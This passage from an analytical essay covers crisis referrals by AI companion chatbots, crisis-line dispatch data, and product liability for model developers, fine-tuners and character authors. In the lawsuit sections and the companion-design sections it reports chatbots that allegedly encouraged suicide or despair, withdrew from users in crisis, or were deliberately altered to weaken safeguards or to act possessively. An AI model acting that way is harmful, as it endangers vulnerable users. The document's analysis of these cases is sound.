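The result is promising but uncertain. Only 41.3% of the participants answered the follow-up question, and nobody could check their answers. "Tried any of the resources" is a loose measure. Among people who had told the app they weren't in crisis, 40.7% later said they had used a crisis service. The researchers suggest that some of them had been hiding a crisis. That may be right, but others may have counted a glance at a website as use. One of the three researchers co-founded Koko.

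Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, tried the same idea on the Dutch website and recorded what people did. They recruited 1,222 visitors with severe suicidal thoughts who had not said they were very likely to contact the helpline. Everyone gave a reason for their reluctance, most often that their problems weren't serious enough. Half then read general advice, and the other half read a message addressing the reason they had chosen, with quotations from counsellors and from someone who had sought help. At the end, each person could press a button for the helpline or one to leave.

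Among those who finished, 33.1% of people shown the tailored message pressed the helpline button, compared with 35.7% of those shown the general advice, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People who read the tailored message did say they were more likely to get in touch later. Self-reports also improved in the Koko trial, but the Dutch trial gives a reason to distrust them, since the tailored message did not change people's immediate behaviour.

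More hopefully, about a third of these reluctant visitors in each group pressed the button, while fewer than one in ten ordinary test-takers reach the helpline page. The study's participants aren't strictly comparable with ordinary test-takers, because people who agree to join a study may be more willing to seek help, and over a third of the participants dropped out before the end. But a single button offered at the right moment may do more than careful wording. Nobody knows how many of those who pressed it went on to speak to a counsellor.

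Neither trial involved an AI companion, and a companion's user may be harder to persuade to call, because someone who prefers chatting already has something to chat to. Ueda-Ballmer surveyed adults under 50 in 2026 and found that far more named generative AI than 988 as a possible source of support. On present evidence, the weakest step is between seeing the number and calling it, and a supplier can't assume that most users who see a number will use it.

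### Do repeated referrals drive people away?

Some critics think hotline messages can do harm. Miers and Yeh, in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, argue that fear of lawsuits will lead companies to push 988 at the first mention of distress or end the conversation. They write that these responses can cause shame, deepen hopelessness and frustrate people who already know the number and came for something else. They give no figures for how often this happens.

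Some evidence supports parts of the argument. The most common objection among Koko's users was that they wanted to chat, which an automatic message does not let them do. Callers to the lifeline valued being listened to, but a referral to further services made no measurable difference to them. Therapists in the study by Judd and colleagues saw a model become less likely to invite further conversation as its simulated clients disclosed more. If a companion answers every mention of despair with the same paragraph, some users will probably stop mentioning it.

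But none of this shows that repetition itself causes the harm. The Koko and Dutch trials each delivered their message once, and neither compared it with showing no referral. Users could be frustrated by seeing the number a fifth time, or by getting nothing except the number. If repetition is the problem, the companion should mention the line less often. But if users are frustrated because the conversation stops, the companion should continue it, and can repeat the number whenever the danger seems to increase. A developer could test which explanation is right by randomly assigning consenting users to different versions and recording whether they keep talking and whether they contact a line.

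Until someone does, the second explanation is the safer one to act on. Repeating the number may irritate some users, but leaving it out could seriously harm someone who has forgotten it or was not ready to use it the first time. Miers and Yeh also mention a survey of more than 1,000 users of the companion Replika in which 30 people said it had helped them avoid suicide. Those reports have the same weakness as the grateful callers' answers, and they don't cover users whom Replika made worse. They do suggest that talking with the companion itself helps some people, which is a reason not to end the conversation when a crisis begins.

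The evidence Miers and Yeh present isn't enough to support their conclusion that lawmakers should consider shielding AI companies from liability. Clumsy referrals are a reason to write a better standard, and a court could find that a companion is badly designed if it gives a crisis line number and then stops responding.

### Sending help without consent

A crisis line can also send help to someone who has not agreed to it. 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy 2024 Supplemental Guide* (2026) makes this a last resort. Counsellors must first try to agree on a safety plan with the caller and consider every other resource. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2016) explains that if nothing less invasive will keep the caller alive, counsellors must send emergency services even without the caller's agreement.

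How often this happens depends on which calls are counted. Drapeau (2024), in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?*, compiled reports from centres in the network between late 2019 and 2023. Drapeau works for Vibrant Emotional Health, which runs 988 and has an interest in easing public concern about police involvement. Of 1,968,317 calls, 38,759 (about 2%) led to emergency services being sent. In 16,402 of those (0.8% of all calls), the caller had not agreed.

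Dispatch without consent is much more likely for someone in serious danger. The same centres recorded 66,209 callers at imminent risk, meaning the counsellor thought they would probably harm themselves very soon unless someone acted. Dispatches without consent equalled 24.8% of that number. The percentage is approximate because centres counted dispatches and imminent-risk calls separately, and some may not match. It is close to the figure from Gould, Lake and their colleagues, who collected counsellors' reports on 491 imminent-risk calls in 2012. Counsellors sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation in 24.6% of those calls and gained active cooperation in 76.4%. These figures overlap because some calls involved both.

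Anyone writing a reassuring message for a companion should account for this difference. Koko told users who were afraid of the police that such rescues occur in less than 1% of cases. That is about right for dispatch without consent across all calls, but it is badly misleading for the user most likely to want an accurate answer, someone who has a plan and intends to act tonight.

The outcome also depends on who answers the call. In a 2007 sample of four centres, one sent emergency services in 0.5% of calls and another in 8.5%. Hoffberg and colleagues report that volunteers in the 2012 study had more than twice the odds of paid staff of sending help without the caller's cooperation, and that counsellors who worked longer hours did so less often. A more experienced counsellor could therefore probably have avoided some of these dispatches.

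A company that reported one of its users would be in a weaker position than the counsellor, because it would be calling about somebody else. Between April and September 2021, centres sent help without consent in 1,316 calls from third parties about a person at risk, and with consent in 744. A relative who calls can describe the person and perhaps stay with them, but an employee reading a flagged chat may have only an account name and a guess at the location. Even when crisis lines sent help, responders did not find the person in about one in seven dispatches in Drapeau's main sample.

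Outcomes after help arrives are much harder to establish. Prompt medical care can save the life of someone who has already begun an attempt, but the lifeline once sent help too rarely in those cases. Observers in 2003 and 2004 heard 33 attempts in progress, and counsellors sent emergency services in six. The network then wrote new guidelines, and in the 2012 study it sent help in 76.8% of such calls.

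Most imminent-risk calls involve no attempt under way, and in those calls the benefit of forced intervention is uncertain. Many outcome studies leave out the callers at highest risk, and the 2025 interviews excluded anyone who needed emergency services. The research suggesting that crisis lines help therefore can't show that forced intervention does.

People who have received mental health crisis care give mixed accounts of it. In *Exploring the lived experience of receiving mental health crisis care*, one participant said police officers had jumped on, beaten and handcuffed them, leaving them very frightened of the police. The same person remembered two other officers who had talked to them kindly. Most participants spoke well of ambulance crews. Interviews like these don't establish how common such experiences are.

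*Opening the Door Wider to Community Support* reports that mental illness or substance use disorder was present in 21% of deaths involving police, and compares this with the 5% or less of the population who have a serious and persistent mental illness. The comparison exaggerates the danger because the 21% covers a much wider range of conditions than the 5%. The deaths also occurred in all kinds of police encounters, so the figure can't be used to estimate the risk of a visit to a suicidal person at home. Some professionals avoid that risk anyway. Most of the queer therapists interviewed for *I'm Going to Do Everything I Can* preferred not to rely on 911, and one would rather send a client to wait three hours in an emergency room.

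Far more people fear emergency dispatch than experience it. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 adults that Drapeau cites, 41% were concerned that using 988 would bring law enforcement to them, 40% that they would be forced to go to hospital, and 23% that they might end up in jail. Jaroszewski and colleagues note an earlier study in which about 40% of callers with suicidal thoughts named fear of hospitalisation as a barrier to getting help. Sending help to one caller in fifty could therefore deter many people from calling. Neither the poll nor the barrier studies show how many of them would otherwise have called, so we cannot tell whether dispatch saves more lives than are lost because people were afraid to call.

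### What an offline user loses

A hosted service could offer several kinds of help, but only a built-in crisis referral still works on a disconnected device. The evidence for these kinds of help varies a good deal.

| What a hosted service can do | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|
| Recognise a crisis and show a number | Many people who see a number don't use it |
| Connect the user directly to a counsellor | Fairly good for short-term relief, weak for survival |
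| Have a person check on him later | Callers value it; a French trial of later calls found no benefit |
| Alert someone he named in advance | Little, but he has agreed to it |
| Send emergency services without consent | Strong reasons during an attempt, uncertain otherwise |

The most valuable function he loses is probably the direct connection to a person. Conversation with a trained person has the best evidence behind it, and most people who drop out do so while trying to reach one. A hosted companion could open a chat with a counsellor in the same window, while the user is still typing. The man has to leave Mara, find his phone and start again with a stranger. He can still call or text 988 from his phone when his computer is disconnected, but some people will give up at each extra step.

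Losing the contact the user chose in advance may matter nearly as much. A friend or sister can sit with him through the night, which neither a counsellor nor a police officer will do, and his earlier consent removes much of the fear that comes with emergency dispatch. This judgement rests more on common sense than on trials.

Lawyers and journalists will first notice that an offline companion can't dispatch emergency services, which could be fatal for a user who has begun an attempt and can't call for help himself. But dispatch is a small part of what crisis lines do, and a company would often not know where to send anyone. Unlike a hosted companion, an offline one can also truthfully tell a user that nothing he types will bring the police to his door. This may encourage him to speak candidly, but that will help him only if the companion responds well to what he says.

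## Assigning duties to model developers

How well an offline companion responds depends first on the model developer, which usually has more money and expertise for testing than anyone later in the chain. The developer could not have sent help to the man who confided in Mara, but it might still be liable for what it released. If he died, his family would have three main routes:

- **Negligent design.** The developer took too little care in training or testing the model. The family has to prove the carelessness.
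- **Defective product.** The model's design made it unreasonably dangerous, even if the developer was careful. This strict liability applies only to products, and only to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute them.
- **Failure to warn.** The developer knew, or should have known, about a danger that users would not recognise, and did not tell them.

Courts use two tests for a defective design. Under one, they consider whether the product was as safe as an ordinary user would expect. Under the other, they weigh its risks against its benefits and the cost of a safer design. In many states, a family that sues must identify that safer design. But in California, once the family shows that the design caused the harm, the maker must prove that the benefits outweighed the risks.

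A safer design is harder to identify for a language model than for a ladder. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that no specific piece of programming produces a given reply, and quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on how little developers understand about why a model produces the words it does. But the family could compare whole models instead. In the DistressBench tests, Muse Glimmer 30B scored nearly twice as high as the much larger Llama 4 Maverick. Such a gap is evidence that the weaker model's developer could have done better, provided the better model's methods were available when the developer released the weaker one.

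### What *Garcia* decided

The leading ruling on these questions is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the owner of Character.AI, its two founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She said he had spent months in a romantic and sexual relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of her claims. A judge at that stage assumes the alleged facts are true, so Garcia had not yet proved anything.

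Character Technologies argued that product liability did not apply because its app was a service. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, rather than "ideas or expressions within the app". Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, an app maker's review of court dockets, reports that Conway pointed to the alleged lack of age verification and reporting tools. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the product question as still open after the ruling. That is fair insofar as Conway ruled on the allegations alone, before either side had presented evidence.

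The ruling is less useful against a model developer than it first appears, because age checks and reporting tools are features of an app, not of a file of weights. The man's family would be complaining about what the model wrote, which is closer to the "ideas or expressions" that Conway set aside. The family would do better to describe the defect as a pattern of behaviour, such as a tendency to miss signs of crisis however the user expresses them, than to rely on one terrible sentence.

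In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on an encyclopedia ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The federal appeals court held that the information in a book is not a product, but added in passing that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be one. A language model is software designed to produce text, so each side in a dispute over whether it is a product can quote part of the opinion.

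The developer of a downloadable model has more trouble calling it a service. OpenAI describes ChatGPT as "a software-based service", but a developer that hands over a file and has no further contact with the user isn't obviously providing one. Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, writes that courts have typically viewed software as a service, but the decision cited is a 1984 California tax case about programs on punch cards, which is weak support for a claim about dangerous products.

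Whether strict liability applies may also depend on price. A company that gives weights away to attract customers is probably distributing them commercially, but a university laboratory probably isn't, and if it isn't, strict liability would not apply to it. Negligence is the safer claim for a family suing over open weights because it doesn't depend on whether the model is a product or whether anyone paid. In the litigation over teenagers' use of social media, a California judge ruled that the platforms were not products but still let negligence claims proceed. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million against Meta and Google for addictive design (Frances, Pierre and Simpson, 2026, *The Psychiatrist’s Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI*).

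Conway held that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She left that question open, so Frances and colleagues go too far when they write that she ruled against the output being speech "at all". The free-speech group FIRE calls her analysis "cursory" in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Conway refused permission for an immediate appeal, so no higher court reviewed that analysis.

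A developer of open weights could also argue that publishing them is speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, partly because programmers use it to communicate ideas. The argument is weaker for model weights, which people don't read for ideas, and the government can regulate what code does even when the code is protected. Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for what other people post, is also a weak defense when the company's own model produced the words.

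The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle. Garcia dismissed the case with prejudice on 15 October, so she cannot bring it again. The settlement terms are not on the public docket. Other judges may find Conway's reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

### The suits against OpenAI

No court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by 25 October 2026, according to Moen, and none appears to have done so since. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on 1 December, describes families who do not yet know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

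Most of the private claims are in San Francisco, where the state court combined twelve cases in February as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that the number had reached 33 by 1 December. The claims involve adults as well as children. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a court filing that described eight of the early cases, five of them over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

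In the best-known case, the Raines allege defective design and failure to warn. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed their son to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The court has not yet decided whether OpenAI owed a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused the death.

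One of the newest suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His family's lawyers, Tech Justice Law (2026), say that ChatGPT steered him towards philosophy without being asked, and that he came away believing that life is suffering and death would free him. If that is right, a refusal test would have missed the problem, because he had not asked for anything a model should refuse.

State governments have concentrated on advertising. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida did so in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety. Love (2026) reports in *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* that North Carolina parents sued Google in November after their 13-year-old daughter spent months discussing suicidal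 thoughts with its chatbot.

All these defendants run hosted services, but many of the theories would work just as well if they had published their weights.

| Theory | Must someone see the conversation? | Could it reach the developer of downloaded weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Careless or defective design | No | Yes |
| Too little testing before release | No | Yes |
| Failure to warn users about the model | No | Yes |
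| False claims about safety | No | Yes, if the developer made them |
| Failure to redirect a dangerous conversation | No, if the model could do it | Yes, as a design claim |
| Failure to alert police or family | Yes | No |
| Negligent entrustment | Someone must know about the user | Hardly ever |

Negligent entrustment means giving something dangerous to a person who is likely to misuse it, such as lending a car to a drunk friend. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026) lists it first in *Doe v. OpenAI*, ahead of design and warning claims. A developer that posts weights publicly knows nothing about the people who download them, so the theory would rarely apply.

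The Florida State University case shows the same division. OpenAI's lack of knowledge is a reasonable defense against the claim that it should have raised the alarm, but it would not be a defense against a claim that it designed a model that helps people plan shootings.

The states' theory could create legal risk for open-weight developers, who often publish test scores. A developer that advertised a near-perfect score on an old safety test but did not disclose a poor result on suicide prompts could face a claim for misleading the public. An attorney general usually doesn't have to prove that the advertisement caused a particular death.

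### When the model is only one part

The developer will probably argue that it supplied a component and that other people made Mara. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* sets out the US rule for such suppliers. The maker of a component is liable if the component was defective, or if the maker played a substantial part in building it into the finished product and that combination was defective. A company that sells a sound electric motor is therefore not liable when a toy manufacturer mounts it with the gears exposed.

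How well the rule fits depends on what the developer released. A base model only continues text, and someone has to train it further before it can hold a sensible conversation. Most developers also publish a chat version, which is hard to describe as a mere component because a user can talk to it immediately. If Mara's fine-tuner started from the chat version, and that version already missed signs of crisis, the component was arguably defective when the developer released it.

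Experts can check this by running the same tests on the developer's original file and the man's copy. If both fail in the same way, the defence is weak. If the original does well and the copy does badly, the defence is strong, and the next question is whether the fine-tuner is responsible.

The *Garcia* ruling offers some guidance on the second branch of the rule. Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI. Conway still let the claims against Google proceed, partly because Garcia alleged that it had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. Posting weights on a public site involves much less participation. A developer whose engineers help a companion company adapt its model would be closer to Google's position.

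### Relying on someone else to warn

A developer might also use what lawyers call the sophisticated intermediary defence, arguing that it could leave warnings to the fine-tuners and app makers who know what they are building. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), the California Supreme Court held that a supplier need not warn the eventual users itself if it meets two conditions. It must have warned its customer, or sold to one that already knew or should have known about the danger, and it must have actually and reasonably relied on that customer to pass the warning on.

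Special Electric, a broker, supplied asbestos to Johns-Manville, a large manufacturer with long experience of the material. The broker's defence still failed, because the evidence did not establish that it had reasonably relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone. A developer would have a much stronger defence if it signed a contract with a companion company, handed over its crisis test results and required the company to act on them. It would not have that advantage with a volunteer it has never contacted, who is known only by a username and runs the model on one graphics card.

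Courts applying this defence also consider how practical it would be to warn users directly. The developer can't contact users it doesn't know about, but it can put the warning on the download page and use the licence to require anyone who redistributes the model to include it. Common model file formats can also hold descriptive text, which a chat program could display.

### After somebody removes the guard

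The developer's strongest defence is that someone else altered the model after its release. In many states, a manufacturer is not liable for a defective design if someone substantially altered the product after sale and the alteration made it dangerous. Fine-tuning a model and publishing an "uncensored" version closely resembles this kind of alteration.

*Liriano v. Hobart* shows that a manufacturer may still be liable for failing to warn even when the defence applies. In 1993, 17-year-old Luis Liriano lost his hand and part of his forearm in a meat grinder after a week working at a New York grocery. Hobart had sold the machine with a safety guard, which someone at the store had removed. Hobart knew that customers often removed the guards and had begun putting warnings on its later machines, but this one had none.

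New York's highest court held in 1998 that a manufacturer can have a duty to warn about a foreseeable alteration to its product even when the alteration defeats a design-defect claim. It reasoned that a warning costs far less than a tamper-proof machine. The federal appeals court then upheld the verdict against Hobart, reasoning that although everyone knows a meat grinder is dangerous, a warning could also have told Liriano that guards existed and that he didn't have to work without one.

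A similar warning about a model could tell users something they don't already know. People who download an uncensored version expect it to refuse less. Goel and colleagues found that uncensored versions also name the risk of suicide less often, which users probably don't expect. A developer that knows this about its own model could say so in a sentence.

The comparison is imperfect. A label fixed to a grinder stays where the next worker will see it, but anyone who re-uploads a model can remove the developer's warning. Liriano had no say in removing the guard, while a user may have sought out the uncensored version, and the New York court recognised that a manufacturer needn't warn people who already know about the specific danger. The jury assigned Hobart only 5% of the responsibility and the employer 95%, and a second jury later put a third of the blame on Liriano. A developer may therefore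 have a duty to warn about other people's alterations but owe only a small share of the damages.

### Warnings that others copy

In *T.H. v. Novartis* (2017), the California Supreme Court allowed a claim against a company that had not made the product. A pregnant woman took a generic version of an asthma drug to prevent early labour, and her twins later had developmental problems. Federal law requires generic manufacturers to copy the brand-name drug's label. The twins argued that Novartis, which had once owned the brand, should have warned about the risk to unborn children, and that the generic's label would then have carried the same warning.

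The court agreed that the owner of a brand-name drug owes a duty of care to people who take the generic version. It also held, by four votes to three, that selling the brand to another company does not automatically end the former owner's liability for an inadequate label. Novartis had sold the brand in 2001, about six years before the mother took the drug.

A family could use the Novartis case against a developer that has abandoned an old model. People who publish compressed copies often paste in the developer's description, so a warning missing from the original will often be missing from the copies too. The family's claim would be stronger in one respect than the claim against Novartis, because the man's file contains the developer's own weights in altered form, while Novartis had made no part of the pills.

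Their claim is much weaker in another respect. The court relied heavily on generic manufacturers' inability to change the label on their own, whereas no law makes a fine-tuner copy a model description, and a fine-tuner is free to write a better warning. Most courts in other states have also refused to hold brand-name companies liable for generic drugs. *T.H.* is worth citing in California to show that a warning's author can foresee copying, but a case based mainly on it would be weak.

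### New rules in California and Europe

In California, AB 316 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, so the developer can't defend itself by saying that Mara acted independently. The developer can still dispute causation, argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, or argue that the fine-tuner or others were at fault, so the alteration defence remains available. AB 316 also creates no new duty of care, so a family must still establish that the developer owed one.

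The European Union has gone much further. Its new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet, so European courts will not need to repeat the American argument over whether a downloaded model is a product. The directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects that cause death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 rules. Courts may still have to decide when a model was placed on the market if it was released before that date and downloaded after it.

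Many open-weight developers will hope to use the directive's exemption for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Putting software on an open repository does not make it commercial, and the directive's introductory text presumes that non-profit organisations usually act outside business. A charity that publishes a model for anyone to use and change should normally be exempt.

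The exemption is harder to apply to a large company's model, for two reasons. First, the directive describes free and open-source software as having openly shared source code that people can freely use, modify and redistribute, but many developers publish weights without the training code, or under licences that forbid certain uses. Second, the directive treats supplying software in return for money or, in most cases, personal data as commercial, but it does not clearly cover a company that gives a model away to sell more cloud computing. Such a company would be unwise to assume that a free download is exempt.

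A business that builds an exempt model into its own product can be liable for the model's defects, while the original developer stays exempt. Someone who substantially modifies a model can also count as its manufacturer, a rule that mostly affects fine-tuners. A developer outside the exemption can be liable for failing to supply a safety update within its control, but not for a user's failure to install one. An exempt developer could still face an ordinary negligence claim under national law.

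### Duties a developer could carry

A developer's first duty should be to test how its model responds to people in crisis before releasing it. The tests should include long conversations and companion characters, since both expose failures that a single question misses. They should also cover any compressed versions the developer publishes. Encouraging despair or withdrawal should count as a failure, as should giving harmful help. A company that has spent millions of dollars on training can afford several hundred simulated conversations and some clinicians' time.

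Publishing test results would let fine-tuners choose a better base model. A single safety score would not be enough, because it can hide a weakness in one kind of reply. The drawback is that a family suing the developer could use a frank report as evidence. But publishing a weakness also goes some way towards warning about it, while a developer that never tested can't point to a warning and has no excuse for not giving one.

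A chat version should also behave safely by default, even if no fine-tuner adds instructions. Part of this could take little work. A developer could package the model with written guidance from clinicians, like the text that worked well for Goel and colleagues, or train the model to follow such guidance. Other people can remove a default, but most never change one, and if someone does, the developer can show that its own version was sound.

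Providing instructions for companion use is the least burdensome duty on the list. The developer would state whether it had tested the model in romantic or supportive roles, recommend crisis guidance to include, name the tests to repeat after further training, and describe what happens when people remove the model's refusals. A developer that knows from download figures and public forums that people use its model for companionship can't easily claim that this use was unforeseeable, even if its licence discourages it.

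The last duty is to correct dangers discovered after release. Under the *Restatement*, a seller who learns of a serious danger after the sale should warn people if it can identify them and reach them effectively, and if the risk justifies the effort. It normally has no duty to recall the product unless the government orders a recall. This suggests that a developer should post a notice on the download page and release a corrected version, but need not track down copies it cannot find. Some lawyers will worry that releasing a corrected version looks like an admission of fault. Federal courts generally don't let a family use a later improvement to prove that the earlier version was defective, but California's state courts do in strict liability cases.

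These duties would burden some developers more than others. Judd and colleagues used the Allen Institute's OLMo to study how a model's replies changed as clients disclosed more, and Goel and colleagues needed the weights of Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B to trace refusals inside those models. If fear of lawsuits stopped laboratories from publishing such models, researchers would lose one of the best ways to learn why models fail people in crisis.

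The duties should therefore depend on what the developer released and for whom. A company that promotes a chat model to the public could reasonably carry all five duties. A university group that publishes an experimental model could satisfy most of them by stating plainly that it has not tested the model for emotional conversations. Companies would be tempted to attach the same statement to every model, so a court should consider how the developer promoted the model and what it knew about how people used it.

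### Would liability make the replies worse?

Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* uses a legal precedent from the early internet to develop Miers and Yeh's warning that lawsuits will produce blunt, defensive replies. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York court held an online service responsible for a user's post partly because the service moderated its forums. Companies that moderated nothing seemed safer from lawsuits, and Congress passed Section 230 the following year to remove that incentive. Similarly, a developer that trains its model to talk with suicidal people may create more evidence against itself than one that trains its model to refuse.

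OpenAI's answer to the Raines' lawsuit gives this objection some support, because a company that defends itself by counting the times its chatbot recommended help has a reason to make that count as high as possible. Families are also more likely to sue when a transcript shows a chatbot encouraging a death, which is far stronger evidence than a transcript in which it recites a hotline number and the user closes the window. Developers will therefore worry most about the first kind of transcript.

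The *Prodigy* problem arose because doing nothing was legally safe. Courts can avoid recreating it by treating a model's withdrawal from a user in crisis as a possible failure of care, and by refusing to accept the number of referrals it made as a complete defence. A developer whose model gave every sad user the same paragraph would then have to explain that too. Testing before release also helps, because a cold reply scores poorly on a good test even if nobody would have sued over it.

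Techdirt also argues, correctly, that a company can't predict which conversation will end in a death. This is a good reason not to hold a developer liable merely because a user died, but it is a weaker objection to judging the developer on how its model performs across hundreds of simulated crises, since that requires no prediction about any individual.

The liability shield that Miers and Yeh suggest might still be justified if developers had to meet conditions to qualify for it. A legislature could protect developers that test for all three kinds of failure, publish the results and correct serious faults, while leaving other developers subject to ordinary negligence law. The shield should not cover false statements about safety. It would also need a minimum standard of performance, because otherwise a developer could publish terrible results, release the model anyway and still qualify.

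## Assigning duties to fine-tuners and character authors

Even if a developer tests its model thoroughly, the man may talk to something different, because a volunteer trained the model further and a stranger wrote Mara. Such training has become very cheap. Training opus-research's *Ember (ember-qwen3-14b)*, a downloadable companion, took about 20 minutes on one chip and cost about $2.

Whether a fine-tuner or character author was careless depends on what risk their changes added, what they could foresee, and what a reasonable person in their place would have done.

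| Change | Risk it adds | What its author could foresee | Reasonable care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral adaptation, such as compression or training in another language | Usually small, though safe behaviour can weaken by accident | People will use the copy for whatever they used the original for | Compare its crisis replies with the original's, or state that nobody has |
| Training for companionship | Replies that deepen dependence, or stay in role during a crisis | Lonely and suicidal people will confide in it | Test long conversations in character and correct serious failures |
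| Deliberate weakening of safe behaviour | Harmful help, and less recognition of danger | Vulnerable people will download it as well as novelists | Weaken no more than the purpose needs, check crisis replies, and warn |
| Writing a character | Instructions that override the model's crisis response | A devoted girlfriend will hear more confidences than a dragon | Include an exception for a user in danger |

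Anyone who trains a companion also chooses its temperament. *Aiko-350M-GGUF*, by YoussefElsafi, offers a "clingy, possessive, emotionally intense" character that can run on a phone. That may be entertaining in a game, one of its intended uses. But a possessive companion has a reason, within the story, to discourage its user from talking to anyone else, when a suicidal user needs encouragement to reach out to other people.

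A model can write horror or adult romance without overlooking a suicidal user. Changes that weaken refusals can also accumulate. The maker of *Cupid-Qwen3-4B-v0.2*, an "uncensored" role-play model, started from a version that someone else had already altered to refuse less. A volunteer who builds on an altered model can't assume that the earlier changes left its crisis behaviour intact.

The original text of a Tennessee bill would have made it a felony to knowingly train AI to encourage suicide, provide emotional support or act as a companion. Even the maker of a gentle, well-tested companion would have committed a felony. The legislature passed only a request for a study, according to *Public Chapter 1066, Acts of 2026* (2026), the research plan of TACIR, the state commission conducting the study.

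### Characters

A character author may influence a companion's manner more than its fine-tuner does. Ember's maker, opus-research, estimates that the model's voice is "roughly 70% prompt, 30% training". This is an impression of one model, but it suggests that courts shouldn't dismiss a page of instructions as unimportant.

sodkgb, in *AI Girlfriend*, publishes a character that promises emotional support and tells the model to "only act as a girlfriend". A model that follows this literally might treat a crisis referral as stepping out of the role. One more sentence could tell it to put the user's safety first if he mentions suicide. Goel and colleagues reduced faulty replies sharply by placing clinicians' guidance before the user's message, which is where a character description normally goes. The character author can therefore take one of the cheapest useful precautions in the whole chain.

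Authors can also remove a crisis referral by accident. The maker of *Luna*, a companion small enough to run on a phone, recommends adding instructions because the model otherwise responds to ordinary complaints about work by suggesting self-help hotlines. The maker's objection is reasonable, but anyone who recommends such instructions should check that the model still gives a hotline number in response to a suicidal message.

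A lawsuit against a character author would usually be weak. The text resembles fiction, which the First Amendment protects, and the *Winter* decision makes it hard to treat words on a page as a product. The man could also have changed any line. The claim would be stronger against an author who told the character to talk users out of seeking help, because that instruction has no obvious purpose except to keep them from getting help.

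### When a modifier becomes a manufacturer

If a fine-tuner's alteration gives the developer a defence, a family will ask whether the fine-tuner is liable instead. Two rules in the *Restatement* on product liability partly answer this. A business that sells another company's product as its own is liable as if it were the manufacturer, and a business that remanufactures used goods is responsible for their defects. A fine-tuner who publishes an altered model under a new name resembles both kinds of business.

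However, strict liability applies only to businesses, so a hobbyist who altered the model might escape it. The developer might escape it too, because someone else altered the model. The family would then have to prove that one of them was negligent. Courts can narrow this gap by applying *Liriano*, under which a maker may still have to warn about alterations it could foresee.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive has a more direct rule. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, counts as its manufacturer. As DataGuidance explains, the same principles apply to changes made through software. Unless a more specific safety rule applies, a modification is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

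- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Turning a general assistant into an AI girlfriend changes its purpose, and it also increases the risk if the new version encourages despair more often. But whether the purpose counts as changed depends partly on the developer's risk assessment. A developer that foresaw companion use may find it harder to pass responsibility to the fine-tuner. A developer that left companion use out of the assessment to avoid that problem would give the family evidence that it had ignored an obvious use.

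A modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part the modification did not affect. For example, someone who fits new brakes to a car could escape liability for a faulty airbag. Ember's maker could try the same argument, because Ember's training is in a separate add-on file that leaves the original weights unchanged. But each reply depends on both the add-on and the original weights, so the maker would need test results showing that the base model had the same fault.

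Character descriptions probably fall outside the directive, which doesn't treat information as a product.

### The EU compute threshold

A separate EU law, the AI Act, places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, someone who modifies such a model becomes a provider if the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original, though this threshold is only indicative.

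An ordinary companion such as Ember is far from that line. The guidelines allow people to estimate a large language model's training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, or to multiply the number of chips, the training time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed actually used. Alibaba trained Ember's base model, Qwen3-14B, on about 36 trillion tokens. Ember's maker fine-tuned it on one Nvidia B200, which can perform roughly 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision usual for training.

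| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training the base model | 6 × 14 billion × 36 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Threshold | One third of that | 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Training Ember | 1 chip × 1,200 seconds × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP at most |

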